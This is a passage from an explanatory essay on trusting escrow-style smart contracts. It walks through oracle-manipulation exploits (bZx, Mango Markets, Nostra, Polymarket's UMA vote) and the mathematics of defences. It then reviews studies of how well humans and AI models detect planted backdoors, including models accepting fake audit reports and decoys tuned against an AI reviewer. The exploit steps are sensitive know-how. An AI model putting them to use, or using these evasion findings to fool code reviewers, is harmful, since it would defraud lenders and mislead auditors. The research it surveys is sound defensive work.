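The borrower in the example needed 2,000,000 dollars to start, which a flash loan can supply. *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) describes flash loans as loans that last for a single blockchain transaction and need no collateral. One transaction can contain many steps, and if it fails, the blockchain undoes all of them. The lender can therefore require repayment by the last step, with the transaction failing and the loan being undone if the money isn't returned.

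The borrower can take a flash loan of 2,000,000, buy the 500 coins, deposit them, borrow 3,000,000, repay the flash loan and keep the rest, minus fees. Nobody else can trade during the transaction to bring the price back down. If the plan fails, the borrower loses only the transaction fee.

bZx, a trading and lending service, suffered two attacks with flash loans in February 2020. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) reconstructs the one that manipulated an oracle. It involved ether (ETH) and sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar:

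1. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself.
2. The attacker spent about 4,418 ETH on sUSD. This pushed the price of one ether from 268.30 sUSD to 106.05 on one exchange and 108.44 on another, so sUSD seemed to be worth about two and a half times as much as before. bZx took its price from these two exchanges.
3. The attacker deposited 1,099,841 sUSD with bZx and borrowed 6,799 ETH. At the original price, the same deposit would have supported a loan of about 2,733 ETH.
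4. The attacker repaid the 7,500 ETH and had 2,381 ETH left, worth about $635,000.

People who had lent money through bZx bore the loss. Other platforms still showed a price of 268.30 during the attack, so a comparison with any of them would have revealed the problem. *Flash Crash for Cash* notes that bZx used the price without validating it.

Attackers who use flash loans have since moved to other weaknesses. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on a peer-reviewed study in which faults in the contracts' own logic account for 55 per cent of flash-loan losses. That figure excludes oracle attacks funded by other means, such as the two price manipulations described next.

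### Mango Markets and the courts

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He traded with himself in perpetuals (bets on a price with no closing date) on Mango's own token, MNGO. He also bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango used to set the token's price. The price rose steeply, and he borrowed other people's cryptocurrency against his apparent profit. He called this a "successful and legal trading strategy".

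A New York jury disagreed in April 2024 and convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department described the case as its first about manipulation of an open cryptocurrency market. But in May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set aside all three convictions, as TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports.

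The judge vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had told anyone anything false. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out the reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at the trial showed that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable, but the judge replied that the platform had measured its value automatically, so Eisenberg had made no claim about it.

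Prosecutors appealed that December. They argued that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment and that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They also pointed out that people controlled the program and paused it after the attack.

The ruling doesn't allow everything that code makes possible. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court considered Mango's rules irrelevant to Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges and judged those trades by their effect on the wider market.

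In a later case, Judge Jessica Clarke relied on the Mango decision to acquit Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had taken about $25 million from automated traders by exploiting a flaw in software used with Ethereum. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) explains that the traders' expectations about how the system worked were not promises by the brothers.

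Bob would therefore be unwise to rely on a court to make up for a weak oracle. He would probably be better off if Alice had signed a plain statement that she won't influence the breach report, since the Mango judge gave so much weight to the lack of written terms.

### Polymarket's vote on the Ukraine deal

Polymarket lets people bet on future events and uses an oracle called UMA to settle many of the bets. UMA is an "optimistic" oracle, meaning it accepts a proposed answer unless someone objects. According to CoinDesk (2025), anyone can propose an answer by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone else can challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA token vote.

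By March 2025, about $7 million had been bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March, the market's estimated probability of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 per cent, and the bet paid out as "yes" although the two countries had not agreed on a deal. Many users blamed BornTooLate.eth, a UMA holder whose roughly 1.3 million tokens made it one of the five largest participants in UMA's votes.

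It is still unclear whether this was an attack. UMA's supporters denied that it was, according to cryptonewz (2025). *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that any participant had made a large profit, which counts against the theory that somebody rigged the vote for money. The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reports that Polymarket called the event unprecedented. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

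The losers were in the same position whether the voters were dishonest or mistaken. The program they had relied on was supposed to pay the other side only if a certain event happened, but it paid even though the event had not happened.

In another Polymarket bet, an interested party controlled the event. Traders had staked more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the company opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders then disagreed about whether this counted as "live". The question went to a blockchain vote. A party that controls the event doesn't need to corrupt the oracle if the wording of the bet is open to dispute.

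### Nostra's two price sources

The September 2026 attack on Nostra, a lending service on the Starknet blockchain, is useful to Bob because Nostra's price oracle had a second, accurate price and still failed. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) describes how an attacker set up a pool with very little money to trade Nostra's own token, NSTR, at an absurd price. That price apparently reached the oracle through a market-data site. The oracle blended it with a correct quote from another source, even though the two differed by a factor of thousands.

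For eleven minutes, the oracle overstated the price by a factor of about 8,306. One account borrowed roughly $3.5 million in other currencies, although all the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000. According to one independent reconstruction, the tokens securing the loan were worth $421. The attacker did not use a flash loan.

If the oracle took a simple average of two quotes, the false one must have been about 16,611 times the true price. Averaging it with a correct quote halves the error, which makes no practical difference when the error is that large. Nostra should have stopped lending when its sources disagreed so badly.

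Pragma, the company that supplied the oracle, says it had warned Nostra that this price feed was high-risk. Nostra had already paused borrowing against two other tokens in March 2025, when its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback source.

### Average prices over time

A contract can protect itself against brief jumps by using a time-weighted average price. If the price was p₁ for a time t₁, then p₂ for a time t₂, and so on, the average is

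(p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₙtₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ).

A price that someone raises and lowers again within one transaction lasts for no time, so it doesn't affect the average, and the attacker can't use a flash loan. The attacker has to leave money in the pool at least until the next block, and other traders can take it by selling coins at the inflated price.

Take the pool from the example and an average over 30 minutes. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds, so the average covers 150 blocks. To raise it from 2,000 to 8,000 by changing the price for only one of them, the attacker needs a price of

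150 × 8,000 − 149 × 2,000 = 902,000

during that block, or 451 times the normal price. By the formula above, this takes 2,000,000 × (√451 − 1), or about 40.5 million dollars instead of 2 million. The attacker gets 953 coins, and the lender will advance about 5.7 million against them. Unless the attacker can sell back to the pool before anyone else does, the attack loses about 35 million.

In large pools the cost is prohibitive. HackerNoon's *Anatomy of a Multi-Block Attack* cites a simulator's estimate of nearly $599 billion to shift the price by 20 per cent in a single block in one of the main pools for ether. The method fails when the pool is small, or when hardly anyone else has coins to sell into it, because an attacker can then hold a false price for the whole half hour at little cost. An attacker can also do this by producing several blocks in a row and leaving out other people's trades.

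An average also lags behind a real fall in price. If the coin drops from 2,000 dollars to 1,000, the 30-minute average is still 1,500 15 minutes later. The lender will then advance 1,125 dollars against a coin worth 1,000, so the borrower can profit without manipulating anything. A longer average costs more to manipulate but exposes the lender to this lag for longer.

### Several reporters

An oracle can also take the median, the middle value, of several reports. Suppose three honest reporters give 1,990, 2,000 and 2,010, and two corrupt ones give 8,000. The median is 2,010, only 10 higher than it would be without the corrupt reports. As long as more than half the reporters are honest, the median can't be higher than the highest honest report or lower than the lowest. If one of the three honest reporters is also corrupted and gives 8,000, the median becomes 8,000.

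The protection also disappears if the honest reporters all take their price from one pool, because they all report the same manipulated figure. Two reporters are not enough either, since the median of two numbers is their average. Alice may also run several of the reporters under different names.

For the escrow, the reporters would vote yes or no on whether Alice broke the agreement, and the program would follow the majority. They would need independent access to the evidence, because if all five read a log that Alice keeps, she only has to falsify the log.

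### Bonds and time for objections

UMA's procedure is the usual way to handle questions that need human judgement. The bond makes a false answer costly if somebody challenges it, and the dispute period gives people time to challenge. This works only if someone is watching, can afford to put up their own bond, and expects the final judges to be honest. A bond of $750 won't deter someone who stands to gain a million dollars from a false answer that might go unnoticed.

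A dispute period can also run past the escrow's deadline. Suppose Alice breaks the agreement on day 29, and the oracle allows two days for objections before it confirms a breach. The confirmation would come on day 31, but the program returns her deposit on day 30. The program should hold the deposit while a dispute is open and keep accepting reports for a while after the agreement ends.

The escrow's default outcome is a related weakness. If no report arrives, Alice gets the money, so she can win by keeping the reporters silent, without getting anyone to lie. Bob could ask for the opposite rule, under which he receives the deposit unless the oracle confirms that Alice kept her word. But then he would gain from silence, so Alice would have good reason to refuse.

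### What it must cost to corrupt an oracle

An oracle is safe against people who care only about money if corrupting it costs more than they would gain. If the oracle reports the median of five reporters' answers, the cost is that of bribing three of them. If token holders vote on the answer, the cost is less than the price of the tokens needed to win, because the attacker keeps the tokens and loses only what they drop in value, plus any penalty. The attacker also needs only a majority of the tokens used to vote, not of all tokens.

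Suppose Alice could corrupt the escrow's oracle for 40. After a breach, she would pay the 40 rather than lose her deposit of 100, so the deposit deters her no more than one of 40 would. The commitment still holds with the payoffs in the table, because she would gain only 2 by defecting when Bob cooperates. If that gain rose to 50, she would defect and pay the bribe, and Bob would get nothing. A larger deposit wouldn't help, because she could still avoid losing it by paying 40.

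Bob has an incentive too, because he gains 100 if the oracle reports a breach that didn't happen. At a price of 40, Alice shouldn't trust the oracle either. A larger deposit would strengthen his incentive.

The amount at stake also includes every other contract that relies on the same answer. If a thousand escrows of 100 depend on one vote, a corrupt result could be worth 100,000, and a bribe far too expensive for Alice alone could be profitable for a group. Neither party can tell from the escrow's code how many other contracts rely on that vote. The calculation also does not account for a reporter who is careless or who wants a particular result for reasons other than money.

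### A weak oracle chosen on purpose

So far, weak oracles have mostly harmed the people who relied on them. But whoever writes a commitment program also chooses its oracle, and may want a weak one. In Alice's published text, the oracle is a single line, `oracle_reports_breach()`. Bob can understand every instruction and still not know who makes the report, where that person gets the facts, or how much it would cost to change the answer. A proof about the program doesn't help him if its specification assumes the reports are truthful.

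Suppose Alice issues a token and promises to keep its price above 1,500 dollars for thirty days, and the escrow checks the token's price in a public pool once a day. A smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so Alice can choose when the check happens. If the price has fallen to 1,000, she takes a flash loan, buys tokens until the price passes 1,500, triggers the day's check and sells the tokens back, paying only fees. As long as she triggers the check before Bob does each day, the program never records a breach, and she collects the deposit on day 30.

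Bob might notice this and insist on a 30-minute average from a large pool. But the pool may be large only because Alice put most of the money into it. If she supplied 99 per cent of the example pool and withdraws her share on day 1, moving the price becomes a hundred times cheaper, even though the escrow's code hasn't changed.

A weak oracle is also easy to explain away as a mistake. In February 2026 the lending platform Ploutos Money used a bitcoin price feed for USDC, a token worth one dollar. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* reports that an attacker deposited eight USDC and borrowed 187 ether one block after the faulty setting took effect. The loss was almost $400,000. The security firm BlockSec thought the attacker had been watching for such changes. Many others suspected an insider, especially because the project seemed to have deleted its website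 and social media accounts. Neither explanation has been proven.

A week earlier, another lender, Moonwell, was left with $1.8 million of bad debt after its oracle valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. A Moonwell contributor had written the faulty change with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Honest teams evidently make this kind of mistake, so Alice could deliberately choose the wrong feed and plausibly claim it was an accident.

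Bob therefore has to investigate the oracle separately from the program. He needs to know who can change the feed, who supplies its data and the money behind it, and what it would cost Alice to make it report what she wants on the day she needs it. He should check again during the thirty days, because most of these things can change while the code stays the same.

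## What code review finds, by people and by AI models

Besides looking into the oracle, Bob will probably ask somebody to review Alice's program. How much he can trust a report of no flaws depends on how often reviewers find flaws the author hid on purpose. Few experiments with human reviewers have measured this.

### The Hack-a-Vote exercise

In the early 2000s Dan Wallach and his colleagues at Rice University wrote Hack-a-Vote, a simplified electronic voting machine of about 2,000 lines of Java. They split a graduate security class into teams of two. Each team had two weeks to rig the machine without getting caught, then one week to audit versions that two other teams had rigged. The auditors had to compare the rigged versions with the original from memory.

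One team rigged its machine only on terminals numbered above two, because it assumed that testers would set up no more than two. Another team changed the rule for deciding whether two candidates are the same person. If one candidate's full name began another's, as with "Ann Lee" and "Ann Leeson", one of them got the votes of both and the other was missing from the results.

Two teams audited each version. About two-thirds of the planted flaws were found by both teams, and the rest were found by one team, except for an option that cut a voting terminal off from the officials' console, which neither team found. A single team therefore found roughly five flaws in six on average. Some teams noticed a change, such as the rule about names, without working out what it did. Wallach kept using the exercise, and *Hack-a-vote* (2008) quotes him as saying that students "often, but not always" find the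 changes.

The students were not professional auditors and had other courses to attend. But they knew the original program and knew somebody had tampered with it, and the code was short and tidy. A real voting machine made by Diebold ran on more than 50,000 lines of code. An employee of a firm that reviewed it thought malicious code in a program that size would escape notice 99.9 per cent of the time, though this was an opinion, not a measurement.

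### The "hypocrite commits"

Reviewers who don't expect an attack will probably do worse. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to show this with the maintainers of the Linux kernel, who check changes from thousands of outside programmers. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, describes a "hypocrite commit", a small patch that fixes something minor but also adds the last missing part of a serious flaw.

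They concentrated on use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. They found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where some of the conditions for such a flaw already existed. In an earlier case, a one-line patch that seemed to tidy up after an error had completed such a flaw, which stayed in the kernel for five years.

In August 2020 the researchers sent patches to the maintainers under false names. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports a total of five patches from two invented accounts. Wu and Lu wrote that they made sure the patches never got beyond email. A later review confirmed that none of the faulty code had reached the main kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. This reveals little about the maintainers' skill,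 because the researchers never intended to let the patches through, and five patches are too few to give a detection rate.

Wu and Lu's paper reports that maintainers catch only about 19 per cent of use-after-free flaws when the patch involves concurrency (several tasks running at once). This figure comes from a separate set of measurements and is the lowest rate among the factors they compared, so Bob shouldn't treat it as an average.

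The maintainers had not agreed to take part. In December 2020 Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers wrote to the chairs of the conference that had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that Wu and Lu appeared to have experimented on human subjects. The following April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked his colleagues to stop accepting patches from the university and to re-examine all its earlier ones. Wu and Lu (2021) then withdrew the paper because they had not obtained appropriate consent and approval. The University of Minnesota's computer science department apologised in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

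Readers argued about the affair in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One thought the talk of human experiments was exaggerated and pointed out that an intelligence agency could have sent the same patches. Another, who had helped to raise the original complaint, replied that wasted time also counts as harm. The affair wasted a lot of developers' time. Wheeler, who developed the double-compiling check, noted that the kernel's advisory board had thanked 85 developers for re-reviewing the university's code. The board recommended that the university check its own patches before sending them, and that researchers get a guide to working with the kernel's developers.

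### What a warning changes

Consent is a problem for research on planted flaws, because reviewers who agree to take part know to look for them. Braz and colleagues measured the effect of such a warning in a 2022 experiment with 150 participants, using ordinary, undisguised flaws. Simply asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability in a code change. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, did not significantly improve the results further.

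In the team's 2021 experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Many who missed the flaw at first found it after being warned it was there, but 60 participants (41 per cent) still could not.

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the whole of a small web application, rather than a single change. The application had several known vulnerabilities, and none of the developers found them all. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

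Bob should therefore ask his reviewer to look specifically for any way Alice could get her 100 back before day 30. He should give little weight to how many programmers have already used or read the code for other reasons.

### AI models and planted backdoors

AI models make these experiments much easier. A researcher can run the same review hundreds of times, and nobody has to give consent.

For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in web servers and other network software. They gave AI agents the executables and reverse-engineering tools, but no source code. In most tasks, an agent had to say whether there was a backdoor and, if so, where. The team included Michał Kowalczyk, one of the hackers who examined the Newag trains.

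The best agent in their article, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49 per cent of the time, although the researchers thought a skilled person would find the backdoors fairly easily. The models reported nonexistent problems in clean executables 28 per cent of the time, but this false alarm rate varies widely between models. *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page of Quesma, the company behind the test, lists GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest reasoning setting with 46 per cent detection and no false alarms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 49 per cent detection and 17 per cent false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2-Codex's actual false alarm rate may well be above zero.

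One of the failures would worry Bob more than a simple miss, because Claude Opus 4.6 found the backdoor and dismissed it. The researchers had changed a server to run any command that arrived in a particular kind of network message. The model found the function and the instruction that ran the command, but it never checked where the command came from and decided that the code probably belonged to a legitimate feature.

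In *The Deception Delta*, Timo Schefold (2026), who works in a German police unit for financial investigations, gave 22 models the compiled code of 13 contracts that are closer to a decoy escrow. Nine contained a disguised way for a privileged account to take the deposits, two allowed the same kind of theft without a disguise, and two were harmless. The models detected the theft in 41.0 per cent of reviews when it was undisguised and in 21.0 per cent when it was disguised. Claude Opus with extended reasoning did best on the disguised contracts, detecting the theft in 75.6 per cent of reviews. The models raised false alarms in 6.8 per cent of their reviews of a harmless contract built to resemble one of the decoys.

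Hiding the theft in the structure of the code worked better than misleading text. When Schefold spread the theft over five functions, each performing one harmless-looking step, detection fell to 3.5 per cent. He then added a fake audit report that described the theft as a routine accounting method. Detection rose to 49.4 per cent because the report drew attention to the mechanism, but in 63 per cent of those cases the model accepted the explanation and called the mechanism benign. Only about 18 per cent of the reviews in this test gave a correct warning. Schefold also counts the reviews that called the mechanism benign as detections, so his overall figure of 21.0 per cent overstates how often the models gave a correct warning.

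Warnings did not help the models as they had helped Braz's reviewers. Schefold tried six sets of instructions, including one explaining that contracts may be deliberately misleading, and detection on the disguised contracts stayed between 19.4 and 22.6 per cent.

In a smaller test with eight models and eight contracts, detection rose from 41.7 per cent when the models read compiled code to 97.9 per cent (235 of 240 reviews) when they read source code. The models raised one false alarm in 40 reviews of the harmless lookalike. Because Alice publishes her source code, Bob would like to rely on the 97.9 per cent figure.

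He should be careful with it, because Schefold designed the disguises for a reader of compiled code. The instructions that take the money are visible in the source code. A contract like Tynan Richards's fake timelock, whose trick all eight contest judges missed, contains no such instructions, only ordinary ones that run in an unexpected order. Schefold's test doesn't measure how often a model would notice this kind of trick.

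### AI models and accidental flaws

The larger tests of contract review use flaws that honest programmers left by mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark, developed with the investment firm Paradigm, of 117 such flaws from 40 audits. An agent audits a whole project and is scored on the share of the known flaws it finds. Agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw. The benchmark cannot reliably tell whether any other flaws an agent reports are real, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

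Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated the test with 26 combinations of models and supporting software. The best combination found 47.5 per cent of the flaws. That score may be too high, because most of the audit reports were public before the models were released and could have been in their training data. The researchers therefore collected 22 real attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 65 per cent of these attacks, but each case had exactly one flaw, so the two scores are hard to compare.

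OpenZeppelin (2026) checked part of the benchmark and found that at least four of the flaws listed as "high severity" could not be exploited. One relied on a subtraction wrapping around when the result falls below zero, which current versions of Solidity prevent. An agent that correctly ignored such a flaw would lose marks. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has an interest in doubting automated ones, but anyone can check its technical objections.

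These scores don't apply directly to the escrow. It is far smaller than the projects in the benchmark, which should make it easier to review, but its author may have hidden the flaw deliberately. The models in both tests date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### How much a clean review is worth

Suppose Bob gains 1 by relying on an honest program and loses 9 by relying on a decoy. If p is the chance that the program is a decoy, relying on it is worthwhile when

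(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 > 0,

which means p must be below 10 per cent.

Before the review, Bob thinks an honest program and a decoy are equally likely. His reviewer catches 60 per cent of decoys and wrongly raises the alarm on 10 per cent of honest programs. Out of 200 programs, 100 are decoys and 40 of them pass, while 90 of the 100 honest ones pass. If Alice's program passes, the chance that it is a decoy is

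40 / (40 + 90) ≈ 31 per cent.

That is better than 50 per cent, but Bob still loses about 2.1 on average if he relies on the program. To get below 10 per cent, he needs a review that catches more than 90 of the 100 decoys. A Hack-a-Vote team that caught five in six, with the same false-alarm rate, would leave him at about 16 per cent.

The same calculation for the AI reviewers gives:

| Review | Decoys caught | False alarms | Chance of a decoy after a clean result |
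|---|---|---|---|
| Executables, GPT-5.2-Codex (Quesma) | 46% | 0% | 35% |
| Executables, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Quesma) | 49% | 17% | 38% |
| Compiled contracts, 22 models (Schefold) | 21% | 7% | 46% |
| Contract source code, eight models (Schefold) | 98% | 2.5% | 2% |

Only the last row would justify relying on the program, and only if Alice's trick is as visible in the source code as Schefold's tricks were.

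Bob's initial opinion of Alice matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If he had put the chance of a decoy at 20 per cent instead of 50, the review that catches 60 per cent of decoys would have lowered his estimate to exactly 10 per cent if it found nothing. At that level he is indifferent between relying on the program and not relying on it. If he had started below 10 per cent, he could have relied on the program without any review.

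An alarm is also more likely to be false when decoys are rare. If one program in a thousand is a decoy, this reviewer flags about 167 honest programs for every decoy it catches. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, found that language models have very high false-alarm rates when simply asked whether a flaw is real. He has them supply evidence that ordinary software can check. Bob could ask the reviewer for a sequence of inputs that releases the deposit early, then run it on a copy of the escrow.

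This removes nearly all false alarms, but it may also discard correct findings. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, agents identified up to 65 per cent of the flaws behind the real attacks, but all five agents that tried to carry out the attacks failed in all 22 cases. Those agents had to make a profit on a copy of the real blockchain, which is harder than freeing one deposit. Still, if a reviewer describes a plausible way to get the money out but can't demonstrate it, Bob should ask Alice to rewrite that part.

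### When the author can test drafts first

All these rates overstate Bob's protection if Alice can use the same reviewer before she publishes. Suppose the reviewer catches 60 per cent of decoys and always gives the same answer about the same text. Alice can write decoys until one passes, which takes 2.5 attempts on average if her drafts are different enough, and publish that one. The reviewer will then never catch the decoy she publishes. Because it still rejects some honest programs, a clean review would slightly raise Bob's estimate that the program is a decoy, from 50 to 53 per cent.

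A better reviewer makes this slower but not necessarily expensive. If it caught 99 per cent of backdoored drafts, Alice would need to write about 100 to get one through. Schefold paid about $626 for his main experiment of more than 8,000 reviews, or less than ten cents each, so 100 reviews at that price would cost Alice under $10. If the model gives different answers on different runs, she can test each draft several times and keep the one that passes most often.

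Schefold developed his decoys in much this way, testing each one on Claude Opus and designing the next to avoid whatever had given the last one away. Opus still caught about three-quarters of them. But when it reviewed two decoys drafted by a different model, it caught them in all 20 attempts. Two contracts are too few to measure how much Schefold's method helped, and they may simply have been easier to catch.

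Bob can make this harder by choosing his reviewer after Alice has published the final text, just as he could choose a second compiler after she had finished. This helps less if one disguise works on many reviewers. Schefold aimed his decoys at Opus, but they fooled most of the other models more often. A human reviewer is harder to practise on, because a person who catches Alice's first attempt may warn others about her.

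### More reviewers, fuzzing and bounties

Suppose Bob hires several reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of decoys and raise false alarms on 10 per cent of honest programs. He relies on the program only if all of them pass it. If their errors are independent, the numbers are:

| Reviewers | Decoys caught | Honest programs rejected | Chance of a decoy after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 31% |
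| 2 | 84% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 8% |

Three mediocre reviewers are enough, though they reject more than a quarter of honest programs. The results from the Hack-a-Vote class are close to what independent review would produce. If two teams each independently find five flaws in six, both teams find the same 69 per cent of flaws and both miss about 3 per cent.

The calculation fails when a trick depends on something that hardly any reviewer knows. If one decoy in eight uses such a trick, no number of reviewers can catch more than 87.5 per cent, so Bob can't reach his 90 per cent target. Schefold's hardest contract, which scrambled the instruction for moving the money, went undetected in 97.7 per cent of reviews across all 22 models. Bob should therefore look for reviewers that work in very different ways, such as a fuzzer alongside people or models that read the code.

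Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, built a fuzzing tool called Lily that compares a new version of a program with the old one. It raises an alarm if some input makes the new version ask the operating system for an unusual combination of services, such as opening a network connection, and the old version doesn't do the same. They planted 13 backdoors, three of them copies of real ones, in widely used software and gave the tool ten minutes per run:

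| | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single changes | 90% of runs | 0.2% |
| Whole releases | 83% of runs | 4.3% |

Lily caught every backdoor at least once in 20 runs, so Bob could do better by repeating the test. However, a prepared attacker can lower its detection rate. Lily learns what is normal from a collection of earlier test inputs. When the researchers slipped 100 inputs that activated the backdoor into that collection, detection fell to 54 per cent for single changes and 46 per cent for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms to about 3 per cent for single changes and 18 per cent for releases.

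Lily would not help much with a new escrow, because there is no earlier version to compare it with. Paying Alice is also normal behaviour for the program, and is wrong only if it happens too early. Bob would have to give a fuzzer his own rule, that no payment goes to Alice before day 30, and have it search for inputs that break the rule. This would probably expose a mistake like Richards's, but the fuzzer could still miss a 64-digit secret trigger.

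Bob can offer a bounty, a reward for anyone who finds a flaw, to get reviews from people Alice can't identify in advance. But bounties also attract worthless claims. Grabowski and colleagues mention that the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many were AI-generated nonsense. Bob can avoid this problem by paying only for a sequence of inputs that demonstrates the flaw on a copy of the escrow.

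Bob should also make Alice fund the reward. Wu and Lu point out that someone who plants a flaw can collect the bounty for it, so if Bob paid, Alice could plant a decoy and have a friend claim the reward. Even if Alice pays, a lack of reports is weak evidence that the code is sound unless Bob knows that capable people looked. A stranger who finds the trick could also sell the secret to Alice instead of claiming the reward. If the reward is 5 and the trick would save her a deposit of 100, she can easily offer more than the reward.

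## Simplicity requirements and restricted languages

Bob can refuse to rely on any program from Alice that he doesn't fully understand, and leave her to write a shorter one. He will reject some honestly written programs this way, but he will also have much less to read. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need more than 500 hours for the Diebold voting machine's code and less than five for a program of 460 lines.

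Short programs can still be misleading, as Forster's false timelock was in the 2020 Solidity contest. So Bob needs to know how much insisting on simplicity protects him.

### Pvote

Ka-Ping Yee wrote Pvote, a complete voting-machine program, in 460 lines of Python to make it easy to check. It is so short partly because election officials prepare every screen in advance and store the pictures in a file, along with the rules for moving between them. The machine only has to show the pictures and record the voter's choices. Somebody still has to check the file, but they can do that before the election.

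Expert reviewers found no bugs in Pvote, which could mean that there were none or that the reviewers had missed them. Yee and his colleague David Wagner therefore gave the reviewers an altered version with a planted bug. Wagner later invited the public to look for it, and Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces his account of the set-up.

The reviewers knew that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. They had a document arguing in detail that the original design was secure, and they could question Yee and Wagner, who warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, Yee and Wagner promised truthful answers to any question the reviewers could have settled mechanically, such as how a Python instruction works. Yee and Wagner had chosen a bug that would not show up in the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast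 at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals.

Wagner's challenge doesn't include the reviewers' results, so it gives no detection rate. The reviewers knew that a bug existed and roughly where it was, which is far more help than Bob would get from Alice. The bug was also planted in a program designed to be clear, whereas an author who designs the whole program as a decoy has more places to hide something.

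Bob can use the same method to test his own reviewer. He makes five copies of Alice's escrow, plants a different flaw in each, and sends them for review along with the original. If the reviewer misses two of the five flaws, Bob can estimate the detection rate at roughly 60 per cent, and he should trust a clean report on Alice's version only as much as that rate justifies. He may still overestimate his reviewer if Alice is better at hiding flaws than he is.

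### Inspection devices that both sides can check

Simple software is not enough if Bob can't understand the machine that runs it. Warhead inspectors have the same problem. Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host country that builds the measuring device and controls the room can make the device show a green light whenever it likes.

Glaser's group first tried a widely available computer. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, by Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, describes a device built from $700 of parts around the Red Pitaya, a small circuit board made for measuring signals. The group argued that inspectors would find it easier to trust a platform that many people use and test, and hoped that outsiders would attack it in challenges like the Underhanded C Contest. But the board ran a version of Linux, a very large program, and its hardware design was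 not entirely public.

Their next device used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Their software takes up about 4,000 bytes. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, sorts them into twelve energy ranges and calculates

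χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ,

where Mᵢ is the number counted in range i and Tᵢ is the number for a trusted reference object. A small total means that the two objects match. The researchers measured a valid object 150 times and an invalid one, which contained a weak extra radioactive source, another 150 times. The results clearly separated the two.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust a processor as old as the 6502. It is so slow that a hidden switch in the software would be extremely hard to implement. A saboteur in the 1970s would also have had to prepare for an inspection system that nobody had designed yet, then hope that nobody found the flaw for forty years. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit.

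The argument from age applies only to chips that are old. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector has to rule out a recent, altered copy. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming a chip's age or using an X-ray microscope to compare its circuit with the known one, but had done neither at the time of writing. The argument also doesn't cover the two expansion cards that connect the detector, because they are new.

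So is the software, and the argument from age doesn't help with it. Åkesson's winning entry for the same kind of inspection was only 66 lines long. In the Apple program, each energy channel's counter can hold at most 65,535. An inspector would want to know what happens at the next count, because a counter that returned to zero would hide 65,536 gamma rays.

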